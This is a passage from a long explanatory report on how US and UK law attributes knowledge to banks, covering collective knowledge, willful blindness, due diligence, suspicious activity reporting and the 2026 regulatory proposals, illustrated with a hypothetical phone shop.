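If Wong told the truth, Murphy knew the rule, knew about the withdrawals and decided to do nothing. Little of this evidence concerns innocent people who each knew only a harmless part of the facts. Nyquist and colleagues argue that the First Circuit, despite its long discussion of collective knowledge, seems to have upheld the finding of willfulness because of what Murphy knew and intended. The jury's acquittal of Murphy on the charge of aiding the failure to report complicates this reading. The verdict doesn't show whether the jurors blamed somebody else at the branch or the organization as a whole.

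In 1997, Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein offered a different reading, which Elliott summarizes in *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*. They called the broadest version of the doctrine "a frightening bedtime story" and argued that *Bank of New England* and the cases before it implicitly required willful blindness. They worried partly that a company might otherwise be punished for mere negligence. NYU's *Getting Comfortable with Collective Knowledge* quotes them on this point, along with Martin Weinstein and Patricia Bennett Ball, who wrote in 1994 that *Bank of New England* exposed companies to prosecution for criminal acts committed "negligently or recklessly".

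Elliott finds a contradiction in the willful blindness reading. A willfully blind person avoids acquiring knowledge, but the employees in these cases already have it, so a company treated as a single mind would have to both know what it is doing and avoid knowing it.

This is less of a problem than it sounds, because a company can hold all the relevant information and still avoid combining it. If a director suspects what comparing the shop's forecast with its deposits would reveal, and forbids the two departments to share files, she is willfully blind in the ordinary sense, and the bank is responsible for her. Elliott's objection is stronger where nobody made such a decision and the files were just never compared. A court that called the bank willfully blind in that case would seem to mean only that it was badly organized.

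Elliott would prefer courts to ask whether the company's controls could take in the information the law required it to act on. He borrows this idea from management cybernetics, the study of how large organizations regulate themselves. Under his test, a tax preparer could escape conviction if an employee, against the firm's policies and usual practice, failed to pass on a client's false information. A bank could not escape conviction if its monitoring system never compared deposits with forecasts.

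The test works well for the phone shop but less well for the case Elliott applies it to. He describes a customer who went to different tellers, none of whom saw the total, at a bank whose rules recognized only single large transactions. According to the court's opinion, the customer used one teller each time, and the bank's memo and manual told employees to add transactions together. The bank had adequate written rules, but its staff ignored them. It might still fail Elliott's test, since he also considers how a company applies its policies.

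### What courts and prosecutors accept in 2026

The D.C. Circuit (2010), a federal appeals court, refused to apply collective knowledge in a civil fraud case, *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (SAIC). SAIC was advising the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on recycling radioactively contaminated materials. It had promised to avoid conflicts of interest but was also working with companies involved in that recycling. The trial judge told the jurors to combine what all the employees knew into "one collective pool of information", and they found that SAIC had knowingly submitted false claims for payment.

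The appeal court threw out the fraud verdict because the jury instruction allowed jurors to find SAIC liable even if no individual knew, or was reckless in not knowing, about both the contract and the conflicting work, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts. The court thought this would amount to punishing negligence. It distinguished *Bank of New England* partly because the intent in that case had depended on specific employees.

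The D.C. Circuit's other reason is more important for banks. The First Circuit had feared that companies would escape liability by dividing knowledge among their employees. The D.C. Circuit answered that the False Claims Act already addressed this danger by covering deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard. If a contractor's structure prevented it from learning that its claims were false, that structure could itself be evidence of either. A court has much less need to add up employees' knowledge when the statute also punishes recklessness.

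In criminal cases, courts have been more willing to combine employees' knowledge than their intent. Nyquist and colleagues cite a 1990 decision about LBS Bank that made this distinction. Massachusetts courts make a similar one, allowing collective knowledge only where the crime requires knowledge and nothing more. In 2015 a federal judge in California let an indictment of the utility Pacific Gas and Electric stand after a prosecutor had told the grand jury to consider the actions of all the company's employees. But at trial the judge instructed the jury that the company had acted willfully only if a particular employee had.

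Elliott writes that most federal circuits have adopted the collective knowledge doctrine but seldom apply it, while Nyquist and colleagues stress how little it has achieved. Both can be right, because letting prosecutors combine what different employees knew helps them little if the crime also requires an intention that they can't prove in the same way.

Even a court that fully accepted the doctrine might not convict the phone shop's bank of money laundering. The bank would "know" the forecast, the deposits and the contents of the police letter. These facts are good grounds for suspecting that the cash is criminal, but they don't amount to knowing it. Combining what employees know can't supply that conclusion, because none of them has drawn it.

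Federal prosecutors have recently become less interested in such cases. In December 2025 Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche and Matthew Galeotti, who then headed the Justice Department's Criminal Division, said that prosecutors should generally seek a criminal resolution with a company only if they could also charge an individual. Galeotti allowed for exceptions, but he particularly wanted to avoid making companies liable for diffuse knowledge.

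This policy could matter a good deal for banks. Halloran, in *The Role of Intent in the Rise of Individual Accountability*, cites Brandon Garrett's study of fourteen agreements from 2001 to 2014 that let banks avoid trial over Bank Secrecy Act violations. Prosecutors charged no officers or employees in the accompanying cases. They may have had enough evidence to do so, but if they usually didn't, the new policy would rule out many similar cases.

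Nyquist and colleagues, whose firm defends companies, still advise them not to relax. The policy could change while past conduct can still be prosecuted, and prosecutors might argue that a company kept its departments separate deliberately.

### Senior managers in the United Kingdom

According to HSF Kramer's *Corporate criminal liability*, a company could once be guilty under English law only if the offender represented its "directing mind and will". This made small firms easier to convict than large banks, where the few senior people who might qualify rarely deal with any customer's account.

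The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 relaxed the test for economic crimes from December 26, 2023. Under the new rule, a company committed the offense if a senior manager committed it while acting within their authority. Mondaq's *Significant broadening of UK corporate criminal liability* (2026) notes that these crimes included money laundering, so the rule already covered the offense most relevant to bank due diligence. Section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) replaced these provisions on June 29, 2026, and extended the rule to every criminal offense in the United Kingdom.

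Under the new Act, senior managers are people with a significant role in running, or deciding how to run, the whole or "a substantial part" of the organization's activities. Their actual influence matters more than their job titles, according to Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026), and a company cannot use a good compliance program as a defense.

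If the phone shop were in Leeds, its account manager would almost certainly not be a senior manager, but the head of the bank's entire retail business almost certainly would be. A regional director with sixty branches would be a borderline case. If the head of retail laundered money by approving the shop's transfers while deliberately avoiding the truth about them, the bank would be guilty too, however good its written policies were. If the account manager did the same thing alone, section 250 would not make the bank guilty, although in the United States the bank could be guilty of her crime.

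The section doesn't combine what different employees know either. One senior manager must commit the whole offense, including its mental element, so a bank would not be guilty by this route if a clerk, a teller and a lawyer each knew a fact that was harmless on its own. The rule also gives a bank some reason to keep awkward details from its senior managers. An American bank gains less from doing so, because its junior employees' knowledge also counts.

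### The lower civil standard in the United States

Most of these difficulties shrink when a US regulator seeks a civil penalty instead of a conviction. Under 31 U.S.C. 5321, the highest penalties are for "willful" violations of the Bank Secrecy Act, but reckless disregard or willful blindness is enough to meet the civil standard, which FinCEN applied to Bank of America. In the criminal case against the Bank of New England, by contrast, jurors had to find a "bad purpose" to violate the law. As Halloran points out, the word is the same in civil and criminal cases, but courts require a different state of mind for each.

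Money Laundering News' *Conduct Performed Without Knowledge Still Can Lead to the Most Serious Penalties* explains how courts developed the civil meaning of "willful" in cases about taxpayers who had not disclosed foreign bank accounts. In *Norman v. United States*, the court used the Supreme Court's definition of recklessness from *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), which covers anyone who takes an unjustifiably high risk that they know about or that is "so obvious that it should be known". The government has to prove this only on the balance of probabilities. This affects banks because the same statute sets the penalties for their violations.

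A finding of willfulness greatly increases the maximum penalty. According to Money Laundering News, the statutory maximum for a business is $500 for each negligent violation, plus up to $50,000 for a pattern of them. For a willful violation, the maximum is the greater of $25,000 or the transaction amount, which is capped at $100,000. If the violation is a failure to maintain an adequate anti-money laundering program, each day at each branch counts as a separate violation. At $25,000 a day, the maximum for one year at one branch is more than $9 million.

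The words "so obvious that it should be known" help a regulator faced with scattered facts, because it need not find an employee who noticed the risk. Suppose the phone shop's bank has no procedure for passing police letters to the people who monitor accounts. Anyone designing the bank's controls should see that it will miss criminal customers, even if nobody has thought about this shop. A regulator could reasonably call the bank reckless. One mislaid letter would probably not be enough, since the risk must be both obvious and unjustifiably high.

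The fear that companies will be punished for negligence is more justified here than in most criminal cases. The difference between a risk that a bank should have noticed and an obvious one is a matter of degree, and a lot of money depends on it. The blog adds that banks must make many of these judgments with imperfect information, under "risk-based" standards that can be very imprecise.

### A formula for corporate knowledge

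Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, proposes to measure what a company knows. Perrier argues that because search tools and language models can now find in seconds what once took a month in the archives, the law should consider how quickly and reliably a company could have established a fact.

The model considers each method by which the company could establish the fact and gives it a score between 0 and 1:

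score = 1 / (1 + cost / reference time) × (1 − total error)

The cost is usually the time that the method takes. The reference time sets the scale for judging whether that is quick or slow, and a method that takes exactly the reference time loses half its score. Errors can arise when the company retrieves its records, when a language model generates an answer from them, and when someone or something verifies the result. If these errors are independent, they combine as follows:

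total error = 1 − (1 − retrieval error) × (1 − generation error) × (1 − verification error)

The company's score for the fact is the score of its best available method. The company counts as knowing the fact under the model if its score reaches a threshold, which depends on the stakes and the legal standard.

Suppose an analyst at the phone shop's bank can run a two-minute query to find out whether the deposits are far above the forecast. The reference time is 60 minutes. The query has a 2 percent chance of a retrieval error and a 3 percent chance of a verification error, and it doesn't involve a language model.

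- Speed: 1 / (1 + 2/60) = 0.968
- Total error: 1 − 0.98 × 0.97 = 0.049
- Score: 0.968 × 0.951 = 0.92

Perrier uses a threshold of 0.7 in a simulation, and by that standard the bank knows the shop's deposits are far above its forecast.

The result depends heavily on the reference time. If it were five minutes instead of 60, the same query would score 0.68 and the bank would not count as knowing. Perrier says that the reference time depends on the context but gives no rule for choosing it. The simulation compares two imaginary companies, one with an old keyword search and one with modern AI tools, as they search 62 invented documents. On one task the old search found everything it needed, without error, in about six seconds. Oddly, the company would still count as not knowing the information, because the search scored only 0.63, which implies a reference time of about ten seconds.

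The model also gives low scores to companies that are bad at finding their own documents. In the task meant to illustrate willful blindness, the old search missed the incriminating documents and scored 0, while the modern one scored 0.83. By the formula alone, a bank could lower its score by storing police letters where they are harder to find. Perrier suggests that a regulator could treat reliance on such a poor search as a deliberate choice to stay ignorant. That may be right in some cases, but the score doesn't measure whether the choice was deliberate.

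Perrier answers that persistently low scores on important facts can show that a company failed to build reasonable systems. In one example, a bank keeps an outdated system for detecting money laundering to save money, and Perrier counts the better system it could have built as an available method. The result is sensible, but the score then measures what the bank could have learned after an investment it never made, which is quite different from what it knows.

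A more basic problem is that the formula has no term for what anyone suspected or why they didn't look. Two banks could both score 0.92 for the phone shop even if nobody at the first has ever wondered about it, while a compliance officer at the second thinks it very probably launders money, writes the query and deletes it before running it. Only that officer meets the *Global-Tech* test of believing that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoiding it.

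To establish willful blindness, Perrier requires evidence beyond a high score that the company was aware of a high probability and chose not to check, such as a senior manager's instruction to run no new screens before the next audit. A high score can strengthen that evidence, because it is harder to find an innocent reason for refusing a two-minute check than a two-month one.

The score also does not account for all the other questions the bank could have asked. An analyst could check any one customer in two minutes, but if the bank has a million customers, checking them all would take more than 33,000 hours. It is easy to say that the bank should have checked the shopkeeper once the police have arrested him, but before then the bank needs a reason to pick his shop out of all the others, so a court would also have to ask what red flags its staff had seen.

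## The questions a bank must ask, and what follows when they go unanswered

A bank can breach customer due diligence regulations without suspecting anything, so the regulations remove most of the advantage it gains from never becoming suspicious.

What counts as a breach differs between countries. In the United Kingdom, the Money Laundering Regulations 2017 apply to each customer separately. A bank that opens the shop's account without assessing the account's purpose breaks regulation 28, a crime with a maximum sentence of two years, though the bank has a defense if it took all reasonable steps to comply. The American rule, 31 CFR 1020.210, concerns the bank's system and requires "appropriate risk-based procedures for conducting ongoing customer due diligence". One forgotten question doesn't necessarily breach this rule, but a bank does breach it if it has no procedure for asking or its staff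 routinely ignore the procedure.

FATF's Recommendation 10, the international model for these rules, calls for due diligence when a bank opens an account, handles a one-off transaction above 15,000 dollars or euros, suspects money laundering, or doubts the identification it already has. The European Union's new version, Regulation 2024/1624, will apply directly in every member state from July 10, 2027.

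### From the application form to the unexplained deposit

**Who is the customer?** Before a US bank opens an account for the shopkeeper, it must collect his name, date of birth, address and an identification number. It must then verify enough of this to form a reasonable belief that it knows who he is, usually by looking at a passport or driver's license.

**Who owns the business?** If the shop is a company, 31 CFR 1010.230 requires the bank to identify every individual who owns at least 25 percent of it, directly or through other companies, and one individual who has significant responsibility for running it. The bank must therefore identify the brother-in-law who owns the shop through two companies. If he had divided the shares among five relatives, and each really owned 20 percent, the bank would have to identify only the person in charge.

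A bank may rely on what a company tells it about the company's owners, unless the bank knows of facts that would reasonably call the information into question. This is one of the few remaining rules that give a bank some reason not to inquire further.

American banks used to have to identify a company's beneficial owners again whenever it opened another account. FinCEN lifted that requirement in an order of February 13, 2026 (*FinCEN Relaxes the Requirements to Identify the Beneficial Owners*, National Law Review, 2026). Banks now collect the information once per customer and update it only when the risk or new information warrants it, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). The old trigger was crude but any clerk could apply it, whereas the new one depends on someone noticing that something about the customer has changed.

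**What is the account for?** To build a customer's risk profile, a bank must obtain and analyze enough information to understand what the relationship is for, according to FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that US bank examiners use. For a phone shop, this information might include what it sells, who supplies it, how many of its customers pay in cash and whether it will send money abroad. A bank needs to ask much less about a nurse's checking account because its purpose is obvious.

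**What activity should the bank expect?** American rules don't require a bank to write down a forecast for every customer. NCUA's *Customer Due Diligence*, guidance from the regulator of US credit unions, says that understanding a customer "may include" knowing what types of transactions to expect. In August 2020, FinCEN confirmed that its due diligence rule doesn't require banks to collect information about expected activity from every customer. They need only enough information to build a risk profile and monitor the account.

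The new EU regulation is more explicit. Before opening an account, a bank must obtain, where necessary, information on the account's purpose and economic rationale, the estimated amounts involved, where the money will come from and go to, and the customer's business or occupation. "Where necessary" leaves some room for judgment, but a bank would struggle to argue that it didn't need an estimate of the amounts from a new business that takes a lot of cash.

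**Does the activity fit?** The bank must then monitor the account to identify suspicious transactions. Under the UK regulations and FATF's recommendation, it must check that transactions are consistent with what it knows about the customer, including, where necessary, the source of the funds. A bank will find this difficult if it never obtained a forecast or anything else to compare the deposits with.

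Banks do most of this with software. Suppose a bank's system raises an alert when a week's cash deposits exceed three times the forecast, or $12,000 for the shop. The second $9,000 deposit in a week would trigger it. If the bank applied a single limit of $50,000 a week to every small business, the shop would never trigger an alert. Whoever sets the limit therefore decides, before anyone is suspected, which customers the bank will ask about.

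**If not, why not?** An analyst who receives the alert may be able to resolve it from the file, for instance if the shop recently told the bank that it had bought the premises next door. Otherwise, someone should ask the shopkeeper. The American regulations never expressly order a bank to telephone a customer about an odd deposit. But they do require it to update customer information "on a risk basis", and the customer is usually the easiest person to get it from. (How a bank can check his answer is a separate problem.)

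Unusual deposits are only one of the things that should lead a bank to ask more:

- The customer changes, for example because the shop gets a new owner or starts sending money abroad.
- The bank comes to doubt something it was told earlier. A returned letter might suggest that the shop's address is false.
- A transaction is unusually large, forms part of an unusual pattern, or has no apparent economic or legal purpose. In these cases UK banks must apply enhanced due diligence, which includes examining the background and purpose of the transaction as far as is reasonably possible.
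- The information is getting old. Under the EU regulation, banks will have to update it at least every year for higher-risk customers and every five years for others. American banks have no fixed interval.

### The duty to report what the bank can't explain

Ignorance is less of a defense under the American rule on suspicious activity reports than it is for most serious offenses, which require some knowledge. For transactions of $5,000 or more, the rule covers what a bank has "reason to suspect" as well as what it actually suspects, so a bank is judged by what a reasonable bank with the same forecast and deposit records would have concluded.

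The shop fits a ground for reporting that was already in the Code of Federal Regulations (2002), which is that a transaction is out of character for the customer and the bank knows of "no reasonable explanation" for it. The same ground covers transactions with no business or apparent lawful purpose, and the bank must examine facts that include the transaction's background and possible purpose. So a bank that doesn't know why the shop's deposits have grown tenfold cannot use its ignorance as an excuse for not reporting them, because not knowing of an explanation is part of what triggers the duty to report.

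The rule has two weak points. First, a bank with no idea what to expect from the shop might argue that the deposits didn't depart from anything. But it would then have to admit that it never understood what the account was for, and probably that its due diligence procedures were inadequate.

Second, the bank need only examine the facts that are "available", and it isn't clear that it must ask for more. It could look through its own files, find no explanation, and file a report without ever speaking to the shopkeeper. That would satisfy the reporting rule, and it might be cheaper than a conversation. But the police would learn only that a phone shop was depositing ten times its forecast and that the bank did not know why. The duty to find out more has to come from the due diligence rule.

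The ACLU's *Financial Privacy, Reporting Requirements Under the Bank Secrecy Act* objects that the duty is extraordinarily broad. It argues that many, if not most, innocent $5,000 transactions meet the test, because a transaction of that size is unusual for most customers and the bank usually doesn't know of an explanation. Read literally, the rule could indeed cover someone who sells a car and deposits $8,000.

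The phrase "possible purpose" makes the duty to inquire somewhat narrower than the ACLU suggests. A bank can reasonably suppose that a single $8,000 deposit came from the sale of a car, or another ordinary source, without demanding the paperwork. But a lazy analyst could use the same flexibility to guess that the phone shop has started selling prepaid credit and close the alert. An explanation has to be reasonable given all the facts, and an untested guess is no longer enough after months of deposits just under $10,000.

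FinCEN and the banking agencies clarified in October 2025 that transactions near the $10,000 threshold do not by themselves require a suspicious activity report, without some reason to suspect that the customer is trying to avoid currency reports. The phone shop's bank has more evidence than that, because the shop's total deposits are also far above the forecast.

In the United Kingdom, the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 applies a similar test to individual employees. A bank employee who has reasonable grounds to suspect money laundering and doesn't report it commits a crime, even if he suspected nothing, and can go to prison for up to five years.

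### When the customer doesn't answer

Suppose the analyst writes to the shopkeeper to ask what the shop is selling and to whom. The shopkeeper ignores two letters and then tells the branch that business is good. This doesn't answer her question, since she already knew that the shop was taking in more money.

Under FATF's Recommendation 10, a bank that can't complete due diligence on a customer should not open the account or perform the transaction, should end any existing relationship, and should consider making a suspicious transaction report. Regulation 31 in the United Kingdom imposes all of these duties, and so will the EU regulation. The reason for the failure makes little difference. A customer who keeps poor records can lose an account just like one who is hiding something, which is one way the system harms innocent people.

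American law gives banks more discretion. If a bank can't verify who a new customer is, it must follow written procedures that cover when to refuse the account, what the customer may do while the checks continue, when to close the account and when to file a suspicious activity report. Banks must have similar procedures for foreign banks' accounts and foreigners' private banking accounts. But no general rule requires a bank to close the account of an ordinary, properly identified customer who won't explain his deposits.

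The analyst's American bank can therefore refuse further cash, close the account, or keep it open and watch it closely. Law enforcement agencies sometimes ask banks to keep suspicious accounts open so that investigators can trace the money. Whatever the bank decides, it must file a suspicious activity report if the deposits are out of character and its only explanation for them is that "business is good." It can take some time to review the facts first, but it can't delay the report indefinitely while it waits for the shopkeeper to answer its letters.

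The customer may also abandon the transaction. When the account manager asks for an invoice for the $60,000 wire, the shopkeeper might tell her to forget about the transfer. The reporting rule covers attempted transactions, so if the attempted wire was suspicious, the bank must report it even though no money moved. Otherwise, a bank could let suspicious customers take their business elsewhere without reporting them.

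None of the rules treats a customer's silence as proof of a crime. Some customers refuse to answer because they are offended or think the bank has no business asking. That is presumably why FATF and the UK regulations require a bank only to "consider" a report when due diligence fails. A customer who refuses to explain one ordinary-looking transfer gives the bank much less reason for suspicion than the shopkeeper does.

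If a British bank closes the account but suspects that the balance came from crime, it could commit a money laundering offense by paying the money out, even to the shopkeeper himself. It can protect itself by reporting its suspicion to the National Crime Agency and asking for consent to proceed. The agency has seven working days to refuse, and a refusal normally blocks the payment for another 31 days. During this time the shopkeeper will want to know where his money is, and the bank has to be careful about what it tells him.

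### Asking without revealing a report

A bank must not tell a customer that it has reported him. Staff sometimes conclude that they can't question him either, because he might guess why they are asking. This worry is often sincere, but it also gives the bank a respectable excuse to avoid questions it would rather not ask.

Five US agencies addressed this worry on September 2, 2026, in FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers*. The year before, three of them had invited comments on check and other payment fraud, and some replies raised concerns about how much bank staff could tell customers. The agencies explained that the law prohibits disclosing a suspicious activity report, or information that would reveal its existence, because disclosure could alert suspects, discourage banks from reporting and endanger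 the people who file reports. The ban does not cover the "underlying facts, transactions, and documents" on which a report is based.

The analyst may therefore tell the shopkeeper that he deposited $9,000 on each of four days last week and ask where the cash came from. The agencies list questions about the purpose of a transaction or the source of funds as examples of communications that don't typically reveal a report. They also list requests for due diligence documents, questions about who is sending or receiving a transfer, and a notice that the bank is closing an account because of suspected fraud. But the analyst may not say that she needs the invoices for a report she is filing.

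The agencies accept that a customer who knows how the system works may deduce that the bank has filed a report, or might have. In their view, the underlying facts alone still don't reveal a report. This position is sensible, because almost any serious question about money could prompt the same guess, so a stricter rule would make due diligence impossible with the customers who most need scrutiny.

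The statement does not change the law or create new supervisory expectations, and banks should still judge their communications case by case. The law firm Morrison Foerster reads it, along with 2025 guidance, as a sign that regulators want banks to be more open with customers. Although the agencies didn't require banks to ask more questions, a bank that asks nothing about an odd deposit will now find it harder to blame the confidentiality rule.

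A bank's lawful questions can still warn a criminal, who may quickly empty the account. FATF's guidance on Recommendation 10 therefore allows a bank to skip the due diligence process if it suspects money laundering and reasonably believes the process will tip off the customer, provided it files a report instead.

British law also distinguishes between asking a question and revealing a report. A bank employee commits the offense of tipping off if she discloses that a report has been made and the disclosure is likely to prejudice an investigation. Guidance from the UK financial industry's Joint Money Laundering Steering Group treats tactful questions about unusual activity as a normal part of due diligence, which should not amount to tipping off. In both countries, it is easiest to ask as soon as the software raises its first alert, when there is no report to reveal.

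### Do the 2026 US proposals narrow the duty to ask?

US regulators proposed two sets of changes in 2026, and neither was final at the start of December. FinCEN published the first, on banks' anti-money laundering programs, in April and took comments until June 9. Three banking agencies joined FinCEN in April, and the Federal Reserve followed in July. Morrison Foerster reported in late October that these rules were still proposals. The second proposal, from November 17, concerns the owners of companies.

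FinCEN's April proposal, *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), would keep the current due diligence obligations "without alteration" and move them into the part of the rule on internal controls. *FinCEN Proposes Reform of AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, reads the proposal the same way. Banks would still have to understand what an account is for and monitor it.

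The proposal distinguishes between establishing a program, which mostly means designing it properly and keeping the design up to date, and implementing it. Once a bank has established a proper program, it would face enforcement or significant supervisory action under the program rule only for a "significant or systemic failure" to implement it. Isolated, technical or immaterial failures would not be enough.

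A bank might fail to ask the phone shop about its cash because an analyst overlooked one alert in an otherwise well-run system. That bank would face little risk under the program rule, since the failure was isolated.

The second bank has the same procedures on paper, but each analyst has 400 alerts waiting, and most go unread for months. As an example of failed implementation, FinCEN describes a bank that does not carry out its controls consistently and on time because its resources have become inadequate. It also expects a bank to recognize such problems from its backlogs. Regulators could act against this bank, and would be justified, because someone at the bank decided how many analysts to employ.

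The third bank never designed a way to compare cash deposits with what it knows about a customer. It may have failed to establish a program, in which case the new threshold would not protect it.

The first bank's position would change less than it seems, because FinCEN has rarely focused on isolated mistakes. *Old Wine New Bottles* (2026), a post on the legal blog Subject to Inquiry, quotes a FinCEN director as saying in 2014 that the agency would act on "pervasive and systemic, or egregious, failures". The proposal would make this practice a rule and also apply it to significant supervisory actions that the banking agencies take under authority delegated by FinCEN. The agencies would normally have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice before taking such actions. These actions matter because an examiner's written demand often makes a bank fix a weakness before it leads to a penalty.

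The proposal doesn't make clear how it would treat a single very bad case. Suppose a bank has excellent procedures, and one manager orders her staff not to question a customer who is laundering $200 million. The failure isn't systemic, and in 2014 FinCEN would presumably have called it egregious. Under the proposal it would have to be "significant", which FinCEN defines as a failure to implement the program "in all material respects". A bank's lawyer could argue that a program that worked for every customer except one had not failed in this way.

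FinCEN gives the example of "consistently ignored warnings or red flags that a program was seriously deficient". Those warnings are about the bank's controls, so the example doesn't settle this case, where the manager ignored warnings about a customer.

The bank would still be at risk, because the threshold applies only to actions based on the program rule, and the duty to report suspicious transactions is in a different rule. If the manager's silence left $200 million of suspicious transactions unreported, FinCEN could apparently penalize the bank for the missing reports. The proposal also doesn't change criminal liability.

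FinCEN's proposed deference to banks could have a larger effect. The agency believes that banks know their customers and risks better than the government does, and it does not want examiners second-guessing banks' reasonable conclusions about particular risks. If a bank decided that phone shops were low-risk and asked them very little, an examiner who disagreed would have to show that the bank's way of assessing risk was not reasonably designed, or that the bank had not followed its own assessment.

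FinCEN has a decent argument for this. Congress has directed banks to give more attention to higher-risk customers than to lower-risk ones, and a bank can't do that if examiners punish every gap in a low-risk customer's file. An analyst who spends her morning collecting forms from retired teachers may never get to the phone shop. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has complained of a "zero-tolerance focus on process and documentation".

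A bank profits from concluding that its customers are low-risk, and FinCEN proposes some safeguards against this danger. If a bank's own testing shows that a type of customer is high-risk and it still treats those customers as low-risk, its program would not count as reasonably designed. Banks would also have to update their risk assessments promptly after any change that they know, or have "reason to know", significantly alters their risks. And they should not dismiss signs of structuring as unimportant without checking for a link to other crimes, such as drug trafficking. This last point applies directly to the phone shop. How well these safeguards work would depend on whether examiners are willing to use them against a bank that defends its judgments as reasonable.

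WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) explains that the November proposal is narrower, covering only the identification and verification of companies' owners. It would make February's relief from repeated checks permanent and confirm that banks may ask about an owner's immigration status and right to work where other risk factors warrant it. It would also stop banks from accepting an individual taxpayer identification number in place of a Social Security number. The tax authorities issue these taxpayer numbers to people who can't get a Social Security number. Comments are due by January 19, 2027.

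This proposal would therefore reduce how often banks must ask about owners and confirm that they may ask about more things. Newsroom America, summarizing the Treasury's announcement, says banks "can obtain" the extra information, so a bank that chose not to ask for it would not be in breach. The chairman of the FDIC (2026), which insures bank deposits, welcomed the proposal and said that giving banks more flexibility to focus on the greatest threats would make due diligence more effective.

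WilmerHale advises banks to be careful about asking the immigration questions. Congress, state authorities or a later administration might examine whether a bank really had a risk-related reason for asking, and whether it passed the answers on to help immigration enforcement. A bank would be wise to write down which risk it is responding to before it asks an owner about his immigration status.

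## Checking where the money came from

Suppose the shopkeeper does answer the analyst's letters. He writes that his brother-in-law put $600,000 into the business, and he attaches a genuine record of the transfer. The record shows that the money came from the brother-in-law's account at another bank, but not how the brother-in-law, who heads a customs service, got it.

A bank doesn't need to look into where most customers' money came from. Enhanced due diligence is for the customers and transactions where it does, and it mainly means doing more to check what the customer has told the bank.

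### What sets off the deeper checks

FATF's Recommendation 12 requires banks to be able to recognize politically exposed persons. Before taking on a foreign one, a bank must get senior management's approval and take reasonable measures to establish the person's source of wealth and source of funds. Afterwards, it must monitor the account more closely. The same rules apply to family members and close associates. For domestic officials, these steps are compulsory only when the relationship is higher-risk.

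In the United Kingdom, *The Money Laundering, Terrorist Financing and Transfer of Funds Regulations 2017* (2017) put this into law and add other triggers, and the bank's duties depend on which trigger applies.

| Trigger | Source of funds and wealth | Senior management approval |
|---|---|---|
| Political office | Bank must take adequate measures to establish both | Required |
| Customer or other party established in a listed high-risk country | Bank must obtain information on both | Required |
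| Unusual transaction | Bank must examine the background and purpose as far as reasonably possible | Not required |
| Opaque ownership that the bank assesses as high-risk | Bank chooses measures that fit the risk | Bank decides |

Enhanced checks also apply if a bank discovers that a customer gave it false or stolen identity documents and it still wants to keep the customer.

The phone shop would set off several of these triggers. A head of customs is presumably senior enough to count as politically exposed, since the definition excludes only middle-ranking and junior officials. "Close associate" includes anyone known to have close business relations with an official, so it probably covers the shopkeeper too. Under the regulations, banks must also consider whether a business handles a lot of cash and whether its corporate structure is excessively complex for what it does. Two companies are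 a lot for a shop that sells chargers. But the regulations also state that a risk factor doesn't always mean the risk is high.

Two of the triggers became narrower on June 30, 2026, when *The Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026) took effect. The country trigger now covers only countries on FATF's "call for action" list, the more serious of the two FATF lists it used to cover. The transaction trigger used to catch anything "complex or unusually large", but a transaction must now be unusually complex or unusually large given its nature. HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026) explains that the earlier wording led to inconsistent or overly cautious interpretations. A company merger, for example, is nearly always complex, even when nothing about it is unusual. Banks must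 still apply enhanced checks wherever they assess the risk as high, so customers from a country no longer covered by the compulsory trigger may still face them.

The approval requirement adds a check on the private banker who usually vouches for a rich customer. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, publishes private banking principles under which a bank should try to accept only clients whose wealth and funds it can reasonably establish as legitimate. Under these principles, the private banker who sponsors the client has primary responsibility for this. That banker knows the client best but also has the most to gain from accepting them, so someone without a stake in the account needs to look at the evidence too.

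Checks continue after a bank approves a customer. UK banks must keep applying the enhanced measures for at least 12 months after an official leaves office, though they can stop applying them to the official's relatives and associates. The EU will set a firmer timetable by requiring yearly updates for higher-risk customers. The Wolfsberg Group's *Source of Wealth and Source of Funds FAQs* also advise banks to review a customer's wealth when something changes, such as country of residence or account activity. A review should focus on what is new without rechecking what the bank has already documented. This saves a lot of work, but a mistake made when the account was opened can go unnoticed in every later review unless someone starts to doubt the original story.

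### Why one answer doesn't settle both questions

A bank can easily mistake an answer about source of funds for an answer about source of wealth. For source of funds, the Wolfsberg Group suggests recording the amount, the method of transfer, the sender, the sending bank and country, and the activity that produced the money. A bank can record nearly all of this without learning how the customer became rich.

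When the brother-in-law's transfer arrives, the shop's bank can't assume that the sending bank has already asked about his wealth, since that bank may have relied on the bank before it. Laundered money often arrives by ordinary transfer from a respectable bank, because the purpose of layering is to hide where the money came from.

A bank can also find a customer's wealth easy to explain but not a particular payment. Suppose a surgeon who has earned a high salary for thirty years and owns two houses receives $200,000 from a company she has never mentioned. She could have that much money of her own, but the bank can't see how this money is hers. The Wolfsberg Group advises banks to establish how a customer is connected to anyone else who provides a material part of the account's funding.

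Checking source of wealth often starts with simple arithmetic. *Best Practices on Source of Wealth Due Diligence* (2025), a paper by Singapore's AML/CFT Industry Partnership, describes a pharmaceutical executive with a net worth of about $20 million. His company's annual reports showed that he had earned around $500,000 a year for the past five years, and he had presumably earned less before that. Even if he had earned $500,000 in every year of a twenty-year career, paid no tax and spent nothing, he would have saved only $10 million. When the bank asked about the rest, he said that his wife came from a wealthy family and that his father-in-law had given them several properties.

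If the executive had deposited only $1 million, his salary would easily have accounted for it. The paper still recommends considering his total wealth, including what he keeps elsewhere, because a customer with a legitimate salary could otherwise split an illicit fortune among several banks and cite the salary at each one. Such an inquiry is quite intrusive and hard to justify for customers who present no particular risk.

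### How much a piece of evidence is worth

A useful way to rank evidence is to ask how much control the customer had over it.

1. The customer's own word is the weakest. It is still worth having in writing and in detail, because the bank can test a detailed story later and a vague one can never turn out to be wrong.
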